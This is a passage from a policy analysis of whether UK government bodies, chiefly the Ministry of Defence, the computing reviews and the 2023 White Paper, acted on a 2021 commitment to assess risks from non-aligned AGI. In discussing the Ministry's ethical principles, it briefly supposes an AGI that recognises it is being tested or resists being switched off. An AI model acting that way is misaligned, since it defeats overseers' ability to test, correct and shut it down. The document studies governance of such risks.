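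The chapter's firmest promise is on nuclear weapons. The Ministry would keep human political control of them at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That wording allows AI in the systems around the weapons, such as those that warn of an attack, but leaves the decision to use the weapons with people. Because a nuclear war started by a computer error would be a catastrophe, this promise fits action 10 of the National AI Strategy, on catastrophic risks, better than the sentence on existential risk does.

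That sentence opens the last part of the chapter, on future security policy. The Ministry then said that its scientific programme and contacts with outside experts must inform its wider analysis. It said it would support the National Science and Technology Council, a new body under the prime minister, with war games, scenario exercises and "red-teaming", in which staff play an opponent. It would also advance strategic studies with allies, academics and civil society. This is the closest the strategy comes to a work programme on extreme risk, since it names methods and a body to receive the results.

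The examples the Ministry gave just before those promises narrow the promises' scope considerably. They include disinformation, deepfakes, the splitting of the world's technology into rival blocs, and shortages of computer chips. The only example it called extreme was a flood of false material that could "overwhelm and paralyse critical national decision-making". In that case, people would be using AI to do the damage, and the AI itself would not have to be non-aligned.

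A few paragraphs later, in a passage on deterrence, the Ministry wrote: "As an enabling technology, AI is not itself a threat". This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 commitment, which treated future AI systems as a possible danger in themselves. The charitable explanation is that deterrence works only on people, so an official writing about it will focus on the threat from hostile states. But the Ministry did not qualify the sentence, even though it appears in the same part of the chapter as the one on existential risk.

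### General AI in a diagram

The words "general AI" appear once in the strategy, in a diagram about human oversight. It shows a spectrum with five levels:

- *Human operated*: a person does everything.
- *Operator assistance*: the system helps the operator.
- *Task autonomy*: the system carries out set tasks once an operator has started them.
- *Conditional autonomy*: the operator chooses an action, and the system performs it under supervision in specified conditions.
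- *Highly autonomous*: the system makes its own decisions "within human-defined goals".

Below the levels, the Ministry placed the technologies that make them possible. Data science and robotics span the whole spectrum, narrow AI starts at task autonomy, and general AI appears only under the last level.

The Ministry evidently thought general AI would let a machine act with very little supervision, but it did not define the term or say when it expected such systems. Its spectrum places general AI at a level where people set the goals, which assumes that the AI would pursue those goals. This leaves out the main problem, non-aligned AI. Covering that may be too much to expect of a diagram meant to explain supervision to military readers, but the Ministry did not discuss it in the text either.

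A second diagram shows how AI technologies useful to defence might develop. One of its three branches, "Broad AI", runs from narrow AI to technologies such as machine common sense, but general AI does not appear in the diagram. The Ministry's projection therefore did not extend to the technology whose long-term risks the 2021 commitment addressed.

The strategy comes closer to research on non-aligned AI in chapter 4, on industry. The Ministry expected responsible suppliers to "actively pursue and engage with cutting-edge research on technical AI safety", which is research on making AI do what people intend, and on interpretability, the study of why an AI system produces its results. It also expected them to disclose the limitations and possible misuses of their systems. These demands are sensible and unusually specific, but the Ministry placed them on companies and did not offer to pay for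 the research.

The same chapter names four centres as sources of expertise on "AI ethics and safety": the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (both at Cambridge), the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The head of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had publicly welcomed the 2021 commitment. The Ministry wrote that defence must harness all the strengths it had listed, including the country's legal system and start-ups, but did not say what it would ask these centres to do.

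### The companion policy

On the same day the Ministry published a shorter policy on how it would develop and use AI. In the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), it set out five ethical principles covering everything from office software to weapons:

- *Human-centricity*: the Ministry must assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, throughout its life.
- *Responsibility*: people must answer for what a system does, and the means of controlling it must be clear.
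- *Understanding*: those who work with a system must understand it, and its results, well enough for their role.
- *Bias and harm mitigation*: those responsible must reduce the risk of unexpected harm, including harm that appears as a system learns or moves to a new use.
- *Reliability*: systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

Applying these principles would catch some non-aligned systems, meaning those with goals their users did not intend. For example, a supply program built to maximise the number of deliveries might learn to neglect the units that are hardest to reach. Under the Ministry's rules, the person responsible should refuse to accept a system without control "commensurate with the various risks", and the Ministry must keep testing the system as it learns. The Ministry also listed unpredictability and human control among the main challenges of military AI.

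The principles are much less useful for AGI. They cover systems that the Ministry develops or uses, but a non-aligned AGI might come from a private laboratory or another country. They also depend on people being able to test a system well enough to know how it will behave, and to withdraw it if they are wrong. Those conditions would not hold for an AGI that understood it was being tested or could resist being switched off. The principles are reasonable as rules for responsible military use, which is what the Ministry was writing.

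In one passage the Ministry compared AI to electricity. People planning a major electrically powered system would not begin by debating whether electricity made it unsafe. They would decide what they wanted, and engineers would deal with safety during design, manufacture and use. The Ministry proposed to treat AI the same way and avoid "early self-imposed limitations", though it conceded that some ideas might prove impossible to deliver safely. The comparison suits the AI of 2022 fairly well, but the case for worrying about AGI rests on its ability to choose how to reach a goal, which electricity lacks.

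The Ministry said the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any, and that there must be "context-appropriate" human involvement in weapons that select and attack targets. This did not always mean supervising each shot. For example, a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles might need defences that fire faster than a person could react, and people could control them by setting limits in advance.

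The Ministry had developed the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (CDEI, 2022) describes 18 months of work with over 100 people, including workshops in which experts imagined future uses of military AI and discussed how government might respond. That work would have begun around December 2020, nine months before the 2021 commitment, so the principles are poor evidence that anyone was carrying out the commitment.

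An ethics panel also advised the Ministry of Defence. It had met three times by June 2022, and the Ministry stated that the panel had not been involved in creating policy on AI safety. Its members were experts in military ethics, law and AI, together with senior officials and officers. None of those on the published list came from the four centres that the Ministry had praised in its strategy.

### Whether one sentence is a programme

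One objection is that the Ministry of Defence was trying to adopt AI faster and mentioned existential risk only in passing. Jeremy Quin, the minister who launched the strategy, said that future conflicts "may be won or lost on the speed and efficacy of AI technology", according to techUK's *Ministry of Defence publishes Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In the strategy's chapter on global risks, the Ministry described its "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues did not impede its own legitimate development of AI. The Ministry's four immediate priorities were better data, the new centre, the responsible-use policy and technology roadmaps.

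The strategy did include ways to act on a general statement. Every major part of defence had six months to respond formally. The two senior leaders in charge, one civilian and one military, would then own an implementation plan, review progress every year and oversee a new version after two years. The Ministry did not promise to publish the responses, the plan or the annual reviews. Someone may have raised extreme risks in one of them, but a department that responded only to the priorities would have had no reason to.

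Horizon scanning presents the same difficulty. In the strategy, the Ministry promised to maintain programmes that would keep defence abreast of the latest breakthroughs, but it listed this among ways to speed up adoption. In the companion policy, it wrote that the Defence Safety Authority, its internal safety regulator, already monitored developments in AI capability. That is the closest match to the horizon scanning for AI safety that the government had promised in 2021, but the Authority's job was to prevent accidents with military equipment and activities, and the Ministry did not mention long-term risk there.

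The delay makes the existential-risk sentence harder to date. The strategy mentions the war in Ukraine, so officials were revising it in 2022, but other parts look older. It reports that the Defence AI Centre reached initial operating capability in April 2022, yet elsewhere still lists this as a priority. The companion policy once refers to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021". Much of the text may therefore date from late 2021, when the National AI Strategy was new. If the existential-risk sentence does too, it is evidence that officials shared the concern then and did not cut the sentence during months of revision, but it is weaker evidence of interest in mid-2022.

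Defence officials have better reasons for secrecy than civilian ones, and the Ministry could have studied extreme risks without publishing anything. But it publicly discussed nuclear weapons, accidents and escalation, and set out actions on each. For existential risk, it named no one responsible and set no budget or deadline. The evidence supports only the conclusion that somebody in the Ministry thought the subject belonged in official policy and that the Ministry's leaders allowed it to stay there.

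The civilian side of government left the sentence out when it recorded the Ministry's new policy in the Action Plan. Also in July 2022, Dstl, the Ministry's science laboratory, announced a research centre. Dstl's *Launching the Defence Centre for AI Research* (2022) quotes a scientist saying the centre would focus on "developing and applying AI ethically in defence contexts". AIwire's *UK's MoD Launches 'Defence Centre for AI Research'* (2022) lists war games, teaching machines from small amounts of data, and "understanding the limits of AI models" among its topics. Work on the limits of models could help with safety, but the centre's general purpose was to remove obstacles to more capable AI.

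### What the Ministry published later

A better test is whether the Ministry returned to the subject. It had a good opportunity after December 2023, when a House of Lords committee published a report on AI in weapons. The committee recommended, among other things, that the government apply the Bletchley Declaration to defence. Britain and other countries had agreed the declaration, a statement on the risks of AI, the month before.

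*The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) said the Declaration's principles were already well aligned with the government's own. The Ministry would keep working with the new AI Safety Institute, a civilian body, to understand threats from "Frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems. Work was also under way across government to monitor trends and identify the most worrying risks to national security. The reply does not mention existential risk. Its summary of the dangers in the 2022 strategy covers adversaries adopting AI and hostile groups misusing it. The committee had asked about enemy weapons at that point, so the omission proves little. But by 2024 the Ministry was supporting others' work on the most capable AI and did not claim to have led it.

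The Lords wanted Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from the command and control of nuclear weapons. The UK government did not take up this proposal, but it repeated its 2022 promise of human political control over them almost word for word.

Other defence publications were about using AI well or using it more. The playbook of January 2024 was meant to show the breadth of opportunities for AI, according to techUK's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre publishes Defence AI Playbook*. Later that year the Ministry of Defence turned its ethical principles into detailed internal rules, which its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes as policy directives for responsible AI. The Ministry does not appear to have published the new version of the strategy due around June 2024.

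In June 2026, defence leaders promised a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in a letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026). They said Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries, and committed the Ministry to regular briefings on the most capable models, an assessment of how AI changes deterrence, and work with the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) on ways to evaluate any model quickly. People worried about extreme risk would want all three, but the letter mentions neither existential risk nor AI escaping human control.

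The government also launched a taskforce to get AI to the front line, with exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The head of the armed forces, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, announced it in a speech published by the Ministry of Defence as *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week* (2026). He admitted that he was "perhaps swayed by the AI doomsters" and half hoped that progress would slow. He then set aside the debate about predictions and argued that defence must do more with the tools it already had.

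Critics outside the Ministry were more direct about AI that does not do what people intend. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) called for mandatory testing and greater openness about how the armed forces use AI. It warned that checking whether a model is drifting towards misalignment is hard in civilian settings and harder in a war zone.

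## The case that it prepared the ground for 2023: computing, staff and the White Paper

The case that the 2021 commitment prepared the ground for the Frontier AI Taskforce starts with three steps the government had taken by the end of April 2023. It had announced £900 million for supercomputers, recruited an AI researcher to advise the science secretary, and published a White Paper that mentioned AGI. Each step corresponded to something the National AI Strategy had promised to assess: research infrastructure, technical expertise in government and long-term risk.

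The argument is an inference from documents and careers. It is easy to overstate, because a later policy can repeat an earlier one's wording, or turn out to serve the same purpose, without having been caused by it. Good evidence of causation would be an official paper from 2022 that gave long-term AI safety as a reason for acting, or an official who worked on the commitment and then on the Taskforce.

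### Two reviews of computing power

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, running together for weeks or months. By 2022 a few companies could afford this, but universities could not. The Strategy had promised a review of the country's computing needs, and the government carried out two.

The earlier review concerned AI research only. The Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Technopolis carried it out for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. In March 2022 Laird (2022), in *Survey*, invited researchers to take part and described the study as part of UKRI's plans for digital infrastructure, with a focus on AI "as part of the UK's National AI Strategy". The reviewers asked AI researchers, and scientists who use AI, what they needed then and would need in five to ten years. According to Technopolis Group's *Review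 of Digital Research Infrastructure for AI* (2023), the questions covered computing, access to data, and people and skills. The answer, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised it in *So you want to build a world leading AI leading economy*, was that Britain would not become an AI superpower without substantial investment.

The second and larger exercise was the Future of Compute review, which covered all advanced computing, from weather forecasting to AI. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced it in the Spring Statement of March 2022 and launched it on 13 June. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired it. The other four panel members came from the trade body techUK, the consultancy Accenture, and the universities of Edinburgh and Oxford. The panel reported on 6 March 2023.

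The panel found that Britain had 1.3 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity and no machine in the top 25. In 2005 it had been level with Japan. By November 2022 its most powerful public system, ARCHER2 in Edinburgh, ranked 28th and was 56 times less powerful than Frontier, the leading American one. Most public machines were full or oversubscribed. The shortage was worst for AI, as these figures from the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) show:

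| Who had or used the chips | Number of accelerators |
|---|---|
| All British public researchers | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Perlmutter, a public system in the United States | 6,000 |
| Leonardo, a public system in the European Union | 14,000 |
| OpenAI, in 2020 | 10,000 |
| Meta, in 2022 | 21,400 |
| The panel's proposal for British AI researchers | At least 3,000 |

The panel wanted the government to set up the AI Research Resource, the proposal in the last row, by summer 2023. It was to be large enough for every AI researcher in the country to try out ideas and for a few teams to train large language models. For comparison, French researchers had trained one such model, BLOOM, on 384 accelerators over four months. The panel also recommended an "exascale" computer by 2026, meaning one that performs at least a million trillion calculations a second, along with a ten-year plan and a national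 body to coordinate public computing.

### Whether safety was among the reasons

The government wanted computers for science and economic growth, which is an argument against counting any of this as follow-up to the 2021 commitment. The review it launched had three goals, none of which concerned AI safety: to understand the country's computing needs over the next decade, to give researchers and industry "internationally competitive access", and to establish how computing could help make Britain a "Science Superpower". In the UK government's announcement, *Chancellor launches review of UK's advanced computing at London Tech Week*, Sunak spoke of climate models, new drugs and business innovation. The terms of reference, which The Stack quoted, described computing as a "strategic, all-encompassing resource" for the whole economy.

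The review did not come only from the AI Strategy. It also built on a 2021 report on large-scale computing, in which the Government Office for Science had already argued for more public investment and better coordination. Physicists, engineers and weather forecasters would have wanted new computers even if nobody in government had mentioned AGI.

The panel made several points about safety but put none of them in its ten recommendations. It observed that some academics could get enough computing power only by partnering with companies, that they lost independence as a result, and that this had "implications for oversight and safety". It warned that "compute-intensive applications of AI pose novel risks" and suggested that the government might consider ethics and safety oversight of the research. It also raised the possibility of funding research into ways to monitor how much computing power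 is used to train and run advanced AI systems. Such monitoring is relevant to extreme risk because a government that can detect very large training runs can find out who is building the most capable systems.

In the same passage, the panel wrote of Britain's ambition to steer highly advanced AI "in a manner aligned with UK values". This sounds very like the Strategy, in which the government wanted to steer AI in a human-aligned direction, but the resemblance is mostly in the wording. The worry about non-aligned AI is that developers could lose control of what they build. The panel was worried that Britain would have no say in how others developed the technology, which could happen even if every system did exactly what its developers intended.

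People who worked on extreme risks had asked the panel for more. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) stressed the dangers of advanced systems in its evidence and recommended helping researchers to scrutinise them. Another submission, *Future of compute review*, used the Strategy's own aims, such as governing AI effectively, to argue that the government should understand and influence how large-scale computing drives AI. This is the best evidence that the Strategy had some effect on the computing work, because campaigners could ask the panel to act consistently with a published government document. They also supported an AI Research Resource, partly because academics could use it to examine powerful models.

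They were disappointed with the result. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues (2023), in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, welcomed the AI Research Resource but called the review a missed opportunity, since it gave AI risk one short paragraph and no practical recommendation. The five signatories worked at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, GovAI and OpenAI. They proposed four measures:

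- Researchers who wanted large amounts of public computing power would have to show that they would use it responsibly, or accept outside review.
- Companies would report training runs above a very high threshold to the government, at first perhaps voluntarily.
- Firms that rent out computing power would check who their biggest AI customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.
- Academics would get access to the leading companies' existing models, so that they could study them without training their own.

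When the response reminded ministers of the National AI Strategy, it mentioned only the general commitment to safe and responsible development. If the panel had been carrying out the 2021 commitment, these experts would have had much less to complain about. The panel more likely had a brief about competitiveness and added a paragraph on risk because its members, or people who gave evidence, thought it belonged there.

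Governments often have several reasons for buying the same thing, and long-term AI safety could have been one reason for investing in computing. Action 9 linked it to research infrastructure, so officials saw a connection in 2021. But that connection is missing from both the AI Action Plan and the goals of the Future of Compute review. Although the Strategy promised a review of computing, crediting the passage on AGI would require some sign that it influenced the brief, the panel or the money.

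### What the government built

When the government published the review, it also committed £900 million to an exascale computer and AI computing, according to techUK's *The UK's Future of Compute Review is published*. In September 2023 it announced Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, as the AI Research Resource. The panel's deadline had been summer 2023, and the machine still did not exist at the end of October. A second supercomputer, Dawn in Cambridge, later joined the scheme.

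The Taskforce was already at work by then, and its first researchers got their computing power through the prime minister's data science team. Hogarth (2023), the Taskforce's chair, wrote in the progress report *Frontier AI Taskforce* that his team had helped the department and the University of Bristol establish the Isambard-AI supercomputer. Computer Weekly reported that the Taskforce wanted large machines for work such as interpretability research. Isambard-AI had not been built when the Taskforce began, so it cannot have contributed to the Taskforce's creation. However, by June 2023 the review had won the argument for spending public money on AI chips, which probably made the later requests easier.

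The computers did later become useful for safety. The AI Security Institute, the Taskforce's successor, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, the outcome hoped for in *Future Proof* in 2021. But a safety institute could be given time on a national supercomputer whether or not anyone designing it in 2022 had safety in mind. Even after the Institute existed, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* described computing power as an enabler of "scientific excellence, industrial competitiveness, and sovereign capability".

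### One researcher in a department of 1,500

In the 2021 commitment, the government also promised to assess its technical expertise. Ministers do not appear to have published how many people with a technical background worked in the Office for AI in 2021 or 2022. According to Parallel Parliament, the science minister, George Freeman, told Parliament in January 2022 that the Office was a joint unit of the business department and DCMS and answered to both secretaries of state.

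The number of data scientists and analysts at DCMS grew rapidly, from 70 in 2017 to 90 in 2020 and 150 in 2021. In *UK DCMS Invests £20mn in Data Professionals*, Behr reported these figures, which the think tank Parliament Street had obtained through freedom of information requests. But a data analyst who studies broadband coverage or museum visits may know nothing about testing large language models for dangerous abilities.

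In February 2023 Sunak, by now prime minister, created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took about 935 staff from the business department and 800 from DCMS (Trendall, 2023, *DSIT made up of 800 DCMS staffers and 935 from BEIS*). Ian Hogarth, an investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023), he wrote that the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and "just one frontier AI researcher", who had three years' experience.

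That researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join DSIT in April 2023. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, had recruited him. In a later AI Safety Institute report, Hogarth called him Donelan's AI policy adviser, so even the one specialist advised a minister and was not part of a technical team.

Hogarth had reasons to stress how little expertise he had found. He was recruiting, and he measured his own success by how fast his researchers' combined experience grew, reporting 50 years after eleven weeks and 150 by the end of October. "Frontier AI researcher" is also a narrow category that leaves out officials who understood AI well but had never built a large model. Still, he described a large shortfall. Even if the promised evaluation of technical expertise took place, the responsible department had almost no specialists 21 months later.

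The date of Rajkumar's arrival matters, and accounts of it differ. When he left in August 2024, UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that he had advised the department "and its predecessor" for two years. He wrote that he had spent two years creating the AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Summit, the AI Research Resource "and more". Two years would put his start in the summer of 2022, soon after the launch of the Future of Compute review. Hogarth's date is eight or nine months later. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second report that he had been the only such researcher employed "full time", so he may have worked part-time before then, but no source confirms this.

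Whichever date is right, Rajkumar is the clearest personal connection between the computing programme and the work on AI safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits him with helping to found the Institute and to create the supercomputing programme. If he was already in DCMS in 2022, the department had someone with a technical understanding of frontier AI while the panel was deciding to recommend the AI Research Resource. That would strengthen the case that the work of 2022 prepared the ground for 2023, but it would not show that he joined because of the passage on AGI. Hogarth credited Donelan with hiring him.

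None of the Taskforce's senior officials whose careers are public had been responsible for the 2021 commitment. Its director, Ollie Ilott, came from Downing Street, where he had run the prime minister's domestic private office. Earlier he had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on Brexit. Nate Burnikell, the head of safety, had worked on Covid, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees, according to his official biography, the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Ministers seem to have chosen people who could set up a team quickly in a crisis. Most of the researchers came from companies, universities and charities. Some officials from the Office for AI may well have moved to the Taskforce, since it was part of the same department.

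### AGI in the White Paper

The government published its White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, about a year late. The paper kept most of the July 2022 plan, but with five principles instead of six.

The main change was that the government now proposed to do some of the work centrally. It listed seven functions. Several were about helping regulators and businesses, such as guidance on the principles, support for innovators, public education and keeping the rules compatible with those of other countries. Another would monitor how well the framework was working. Two bear on extreme risk:

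- *Cross-sectoral risk assessment* meant keeping a register of AI risks across the whole economy, helping regulators decide which mattered most, and finding those that no regulator covered.
- *Horizon scanning* would draw on the help of industry and researchers.

The government mentioned AGI in connection with this central work on risk, giving existential risk from AGI and biological threats involving AI as examples of dangers with a high impact but a low probability. In July 2022 DCMS had asked regulators to leave hypothetical risks alone and had not said who would consider them. The White Paper assigned that task to the centre of government.

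This is the closest the civilian documents come to the 2021 commitment before the Taskforce, and it is a real change from the two papers of the previous summer. The Office for AI, which had been responsible for assessing long-term AI safety, also worked on the White Paper with DSIT. Officials there could have carried the concern forward from 2021 without publishing anything about it in between. If so, the July 2022 papers left out a concern that officials still held.

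The wording gives that explanation little support. "AGI" was by then a common term, so its appearance in both documents does not show that one influenced the other. The Strategy had described the danger as non-aligned AGI, while the White Paper used the language of official risk planning, which sorts dangers by likelihood and impact. The White Paper also called the risk improbable, a judgement the government had not made in 2021. On a register that weighs likelihood and impact together, a low likelihood score can offset a very high impact score, which would give officials good grounds to work on something else.

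The White Paper refers to the National AI Strategy as background to its plans for regulation, but it does not appear to cite the 2021 commitment or report what had happened to it. It also does not seem to draw on any assessment of long-term safety completed by the Office for AI. If one had existed, the proposal for a central risk function would have been the natural place to use it. The government described the central functions as things it was going to set up, and its first step on AGI was to list it among the subjects they would cover.

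Other causes explain the new functions at least as well. DCMS had raised new institutions and horizon scanning as ideas in July 2022, and Whittlestone had asked for central monitoring in her response to the consultation. ChatGPT appeared while officials were drafting, and by the time they finished, ministers and journalists were discussing language models daily. All of these came after the 2021 commitment and were more directly connected to the text ministers published.

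The passage on foundation models also shows that the government was far from treating the most capable systems as an urgent danger. It discussed the difficulty of deciding who is accountable when many products are built on one model, a problem DCMS had overlooked the previous July. But it concluded that specific regulation would be premature and might hold back innovation, and it left monitoring to the central functions.

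## Did the promised work with security agencies and researchers take place?

By March 2023 the government was proposing central functions that would consider AGI alongside other risks. It had promised much the same work eighteen months earlier, and the three accounts of the 2021 commitment differ on whether anyone did it. If the commitment went dormant, there should be no sign of work between September 2021 and December 2022. If it continued in defence and security, the agencies should have been working on it, perhaps out of public view. If it helped prepare for the Taskforce, officials should have produced something that the people who arrived in 2023 could use.

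No public record shows that any of the promises was completed. Officials did general work on technology and national risk that overlaps with some of the promises. There is no public evidence of the work on catastrophic risks promised in action 10, but how strongly this suggests the work didn't happen depends on who was supposed to do it.

### What the work would have left behind

Most government projects leave traces, even when nobody publicises them:

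- a team with a name and someone in charge
- a publication, or a mention in somebody else's
- an answer from a minister when an MP or peer asks
- a reply to a freedom-of-information request
- a job advertisement, since the civil service normally recruits in the open
- an account by somebody who took part

No team, advertisement or participant is known for the long-term safety work. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who may have been advising DCMS from the summer of 2022, did not mention an assessment of long-term safety in his later account of his work in government. By contrast, the Future of Compute review had terms of reference, five named panel members and a report, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation described the workshops behind the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles.

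Nobody appears to have published a reply to a Freedom of Information request about action 9 or action 10. The Freedom of Information Act lets anybody ask a public body for documents, and the think tank Parliament Street used it to find out how many data analysts DCMS employed. DCMS would have had to answer a request about the Office for AI's assessment or give a reason for refusing. GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 are outside the Act, and other departments can withhold anything that came from or concerns those agencies.

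In the table below, "done" would mean that the public record contains what was promised, and "partly done" means that it contains something that fits a loose reading of the promise. "Contradicted" means that a later official statement is hard to reconcile with the work having happened.

| Promise | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning for AI safety | Contradicted, though not conclusively | The responsible officials still described it as a future task in July 2022 and February 2023 |
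| Cross-government assessment of long-term safety | No public trace | A minister who was asked about such an assessment named none |
| Closer monitoring of AI progress | Partly done | The Office for AI published studies of how businesses used AI, not of what AI systems could do |
| Review of emerging technologies in the resilience strategy | Partly done | The strategy appeared under another name, and specialists thought AI needed more prominence |
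| Narrow and general AI as a top-level security issue | Partly done, at most | A minister listed AI among long-term national risks but did not mention general AI |
| Work with security agencies on catastrophic risks | No public trace | The agencies' known work on AI concerned ethics, law and the security of AI systems |
| Work with leading researchers on catastrophic risks | No public trace | Researchers gave advice through open consultations |

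### Horizon scanning

The six-month deadline for horizon scanning fell on about 22 March 2022, or in September if the web version of the Strategy is correct. Five days before the March date, the Cabinet Office published a long account of how the government watched for future dangers.

The government was replying to a House of Lords committee set up in October 2020 to examine how it assessed and planned for national risks. The committee held 29 evidence sessions with 85 witnesses, used AI as one of its case studies, and published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) on 3 December 2021. It found that the official system failed to account for long-term risks and was biased against risks with a low likelihood and a high impact, which is how most officials would have seen AGI. The last evidence session was on 23 June 2021, three months before the National AI Strategy, so the report is good evidence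 of the system the government started with but can't show what it did next.

In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers said they already monitored the country's preparedness through a "regular horizon-scanning process". They were also setting up a Technology and Science Insights function in the Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, to gather information on emerging technology. The same office would run a project on how long-term trends, such as an ageing population, climate change and the use of digital technology, might create new risks.

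The Insights function is the best candidate for the horizon scanning promised in 2021. It was new, it arrived at about the right time, and a team studying emerging technology would almost certainly have covered AI. But the Cabinet Office did not connect it to the AI Strategy or to AI safety. Its purpose was to support the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, which the UK Government had said in 2021 would help identify the capabilities Britain needed to become a "global science superpower". Staff looking for technologies in which Britain should lead would write different reports from staff looking for dangers, even if they read much of the same news.

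Later statements make it less likely that anyone had set up a function for AI safety. In July 2022 DCMS said horizon scanning for AI still required thought. In February 2023, seventeen months after the promise, a minister said the government would "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning" of immediate and long-term AI risks. Both statements were about the new system of regulation, so a separate function could have existed elsewhere. But the Office for AI was both drafting the White Paper and responsible for delivering the Strategy, so its staff ought to have known if another team was already doing what they were proposing.

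### The assessment of long-term safety

The February 2023 statement was part of the most direct public test of action 9. On 9 February someone in Parliament asked the science secretary what assessment her department had made of "the safety of human-level machine learning systems", and what it was doing to support AI safety research. Human-level machine learning is close to what the Strategy had called AGI, so this was very nearly a question about whether the Office for AI had done what it promised.

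Paul Scully, the minister, replied on 20 February, and Parallel Parliament reproduces his answer in full. He first mentioned the forthcoming White Paper and said the government would focus on real risks from the use of AI "rather than the technology itself". He then listed the AI Standards Hub, launched in October 2022, and the roadmap on checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. He did not mention any completed or ongoing assessment of human-level systems.

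On safety research, Scully cited £8.5 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for "research towards safe and ethical AI". This appears to be the programme that the UK Government had described in its AI Action Plan as research on AI ethics and regulation that would build public trust. Such research is useful, but it is very different from technical work on making powerful systems do what people intend. The minister's choice of example suggests that his officials had nothing closer to offer.

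If an assessment existed, citing it would have been the easiest way to answer a question about assessments. The official who wrote the answer may not have known everything the Office for AI had done, since officials often draft these answers from stock paragraphs and the new department was less than two weeks old. But the answer mentions the Office in its first sentence, so the official could have asked its staff.

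Ministers had more to say once they had documents to cite. When asked about AI safety in July 2025, Feryal Clark pointed to a new National Security Strategy and a government analysis of long-term risks that covered AI, according to Parallel Parliament. She too was defending her department with prepared lines, but hers referred to published work on the subject.

Scully did not deny that an assessment existed, so his answer does not contradict the promise outright. The government also carried out part of action 9 in another form by commissioning reviews of computing needs and research infrastructure. Those reviews had other purposes, and nobody presented their findings as an assessment of long-term safety.

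### Monitoring progress in AI

Of its promises, the UK Government has most to show for monitoring progress in AI, if progress means the spread of AI through the economy. The Action Plan listed research by the Office for AI on how many businesses used AI, how much they spent on it and the staff who worked with it, and how those figures might grow. The Office had also studied how AI research turns into products, with the consultancies Oxford Insights and Cambridge Econometrics. New baseline data on the size of the AI sector was still to come.

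None of this would warn a government that AI systems were becoming dangerous. A survey might show that a sixth of firms used AI without showing that the newest language models could write working computer code, which earlier models had done badly the year before. To follow such progress, officials would have needed to test the leading systems regularly, or pay someone else to do it, and compare the results.

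The Strategy's wording favours this narrower meaning. The government made the promise in the passage on safety, straight after giving the Office for AI the task of assessing long-term risk, and justified it by the speed of AI development. It dealt with business adoption elsewhere in the document. The verdict of "partly done" is therefore lenient. Jess Whittlestone's 2022 call for a central body to monitor AI progress also supports this conclusion.

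### AI among the national risks

The government had also promised two steps through its systems for handling national emergencies: the National Resilience Strategy would review the approach to emerging technologies, and central government would work with the security agencies to consider general AI as a top-level security issue.

The National Security Risk Assessment is at the centre of that system. It is a confidential document in which officials score possible disasters. For each one, they write a reasonable worst-case scenario, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Ministers publish a less detailed version, the National Risk Register. Until 2022 the likelihood scores covered only the next two years. Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had told the Lords committee that "if you take a two year outlook, you get the wrong answer". An official who thought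 human-level AI was decades away would have scored its likelihood near zero, however terrible the consequences.

Committee members had seen the assessment, in a version marked "Official-Sensitive", on condition that they did not discuss its contents. That gives some weight to what one of them, Lord Clement-Jones, said when the Lords debated their report on 12 January 2023. He said he had joined the committee hoping to grapple with existential risks, particularly those from technologies such as AI, but members instead found that planning was inadequate for "generational risks" such as climate change and AGI (Hansard, 2023). That finding rests on evidence from before the Strategy, but he did not say that the position on AGI had improved since.

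The resilience strategy appeared in December 2022 as the UK Government Resilience Framework. Peers debating it were unsure whether it was the document the government had promised. Lord Browne of Ladyton, another committee member, welcomed it as the first step towards a strategy he expected in early 2023. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister, later explained that the Framework was the strategy and that "national resilience strategy" had been its working title (Hansard, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)*, 2023). The AI Strategy's promise was about what this document would do.

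AI became less prominent as the work progressed, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*. When Penny Mordaunt began the work as a Cabinet Office minister in July 2021, she spoke of understanding "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". The think tank wanted the Framework to give more prominence to extreme risks from AI, climate and biology, as the Cabinet Office had first asked. It exists to argue for more attention to such risks, so it would probably have wanted more from any version. Still, it welcomed most of the Framework, including a new head of resilience and a promise that every risk, however catastrophic, would have a clear owner.

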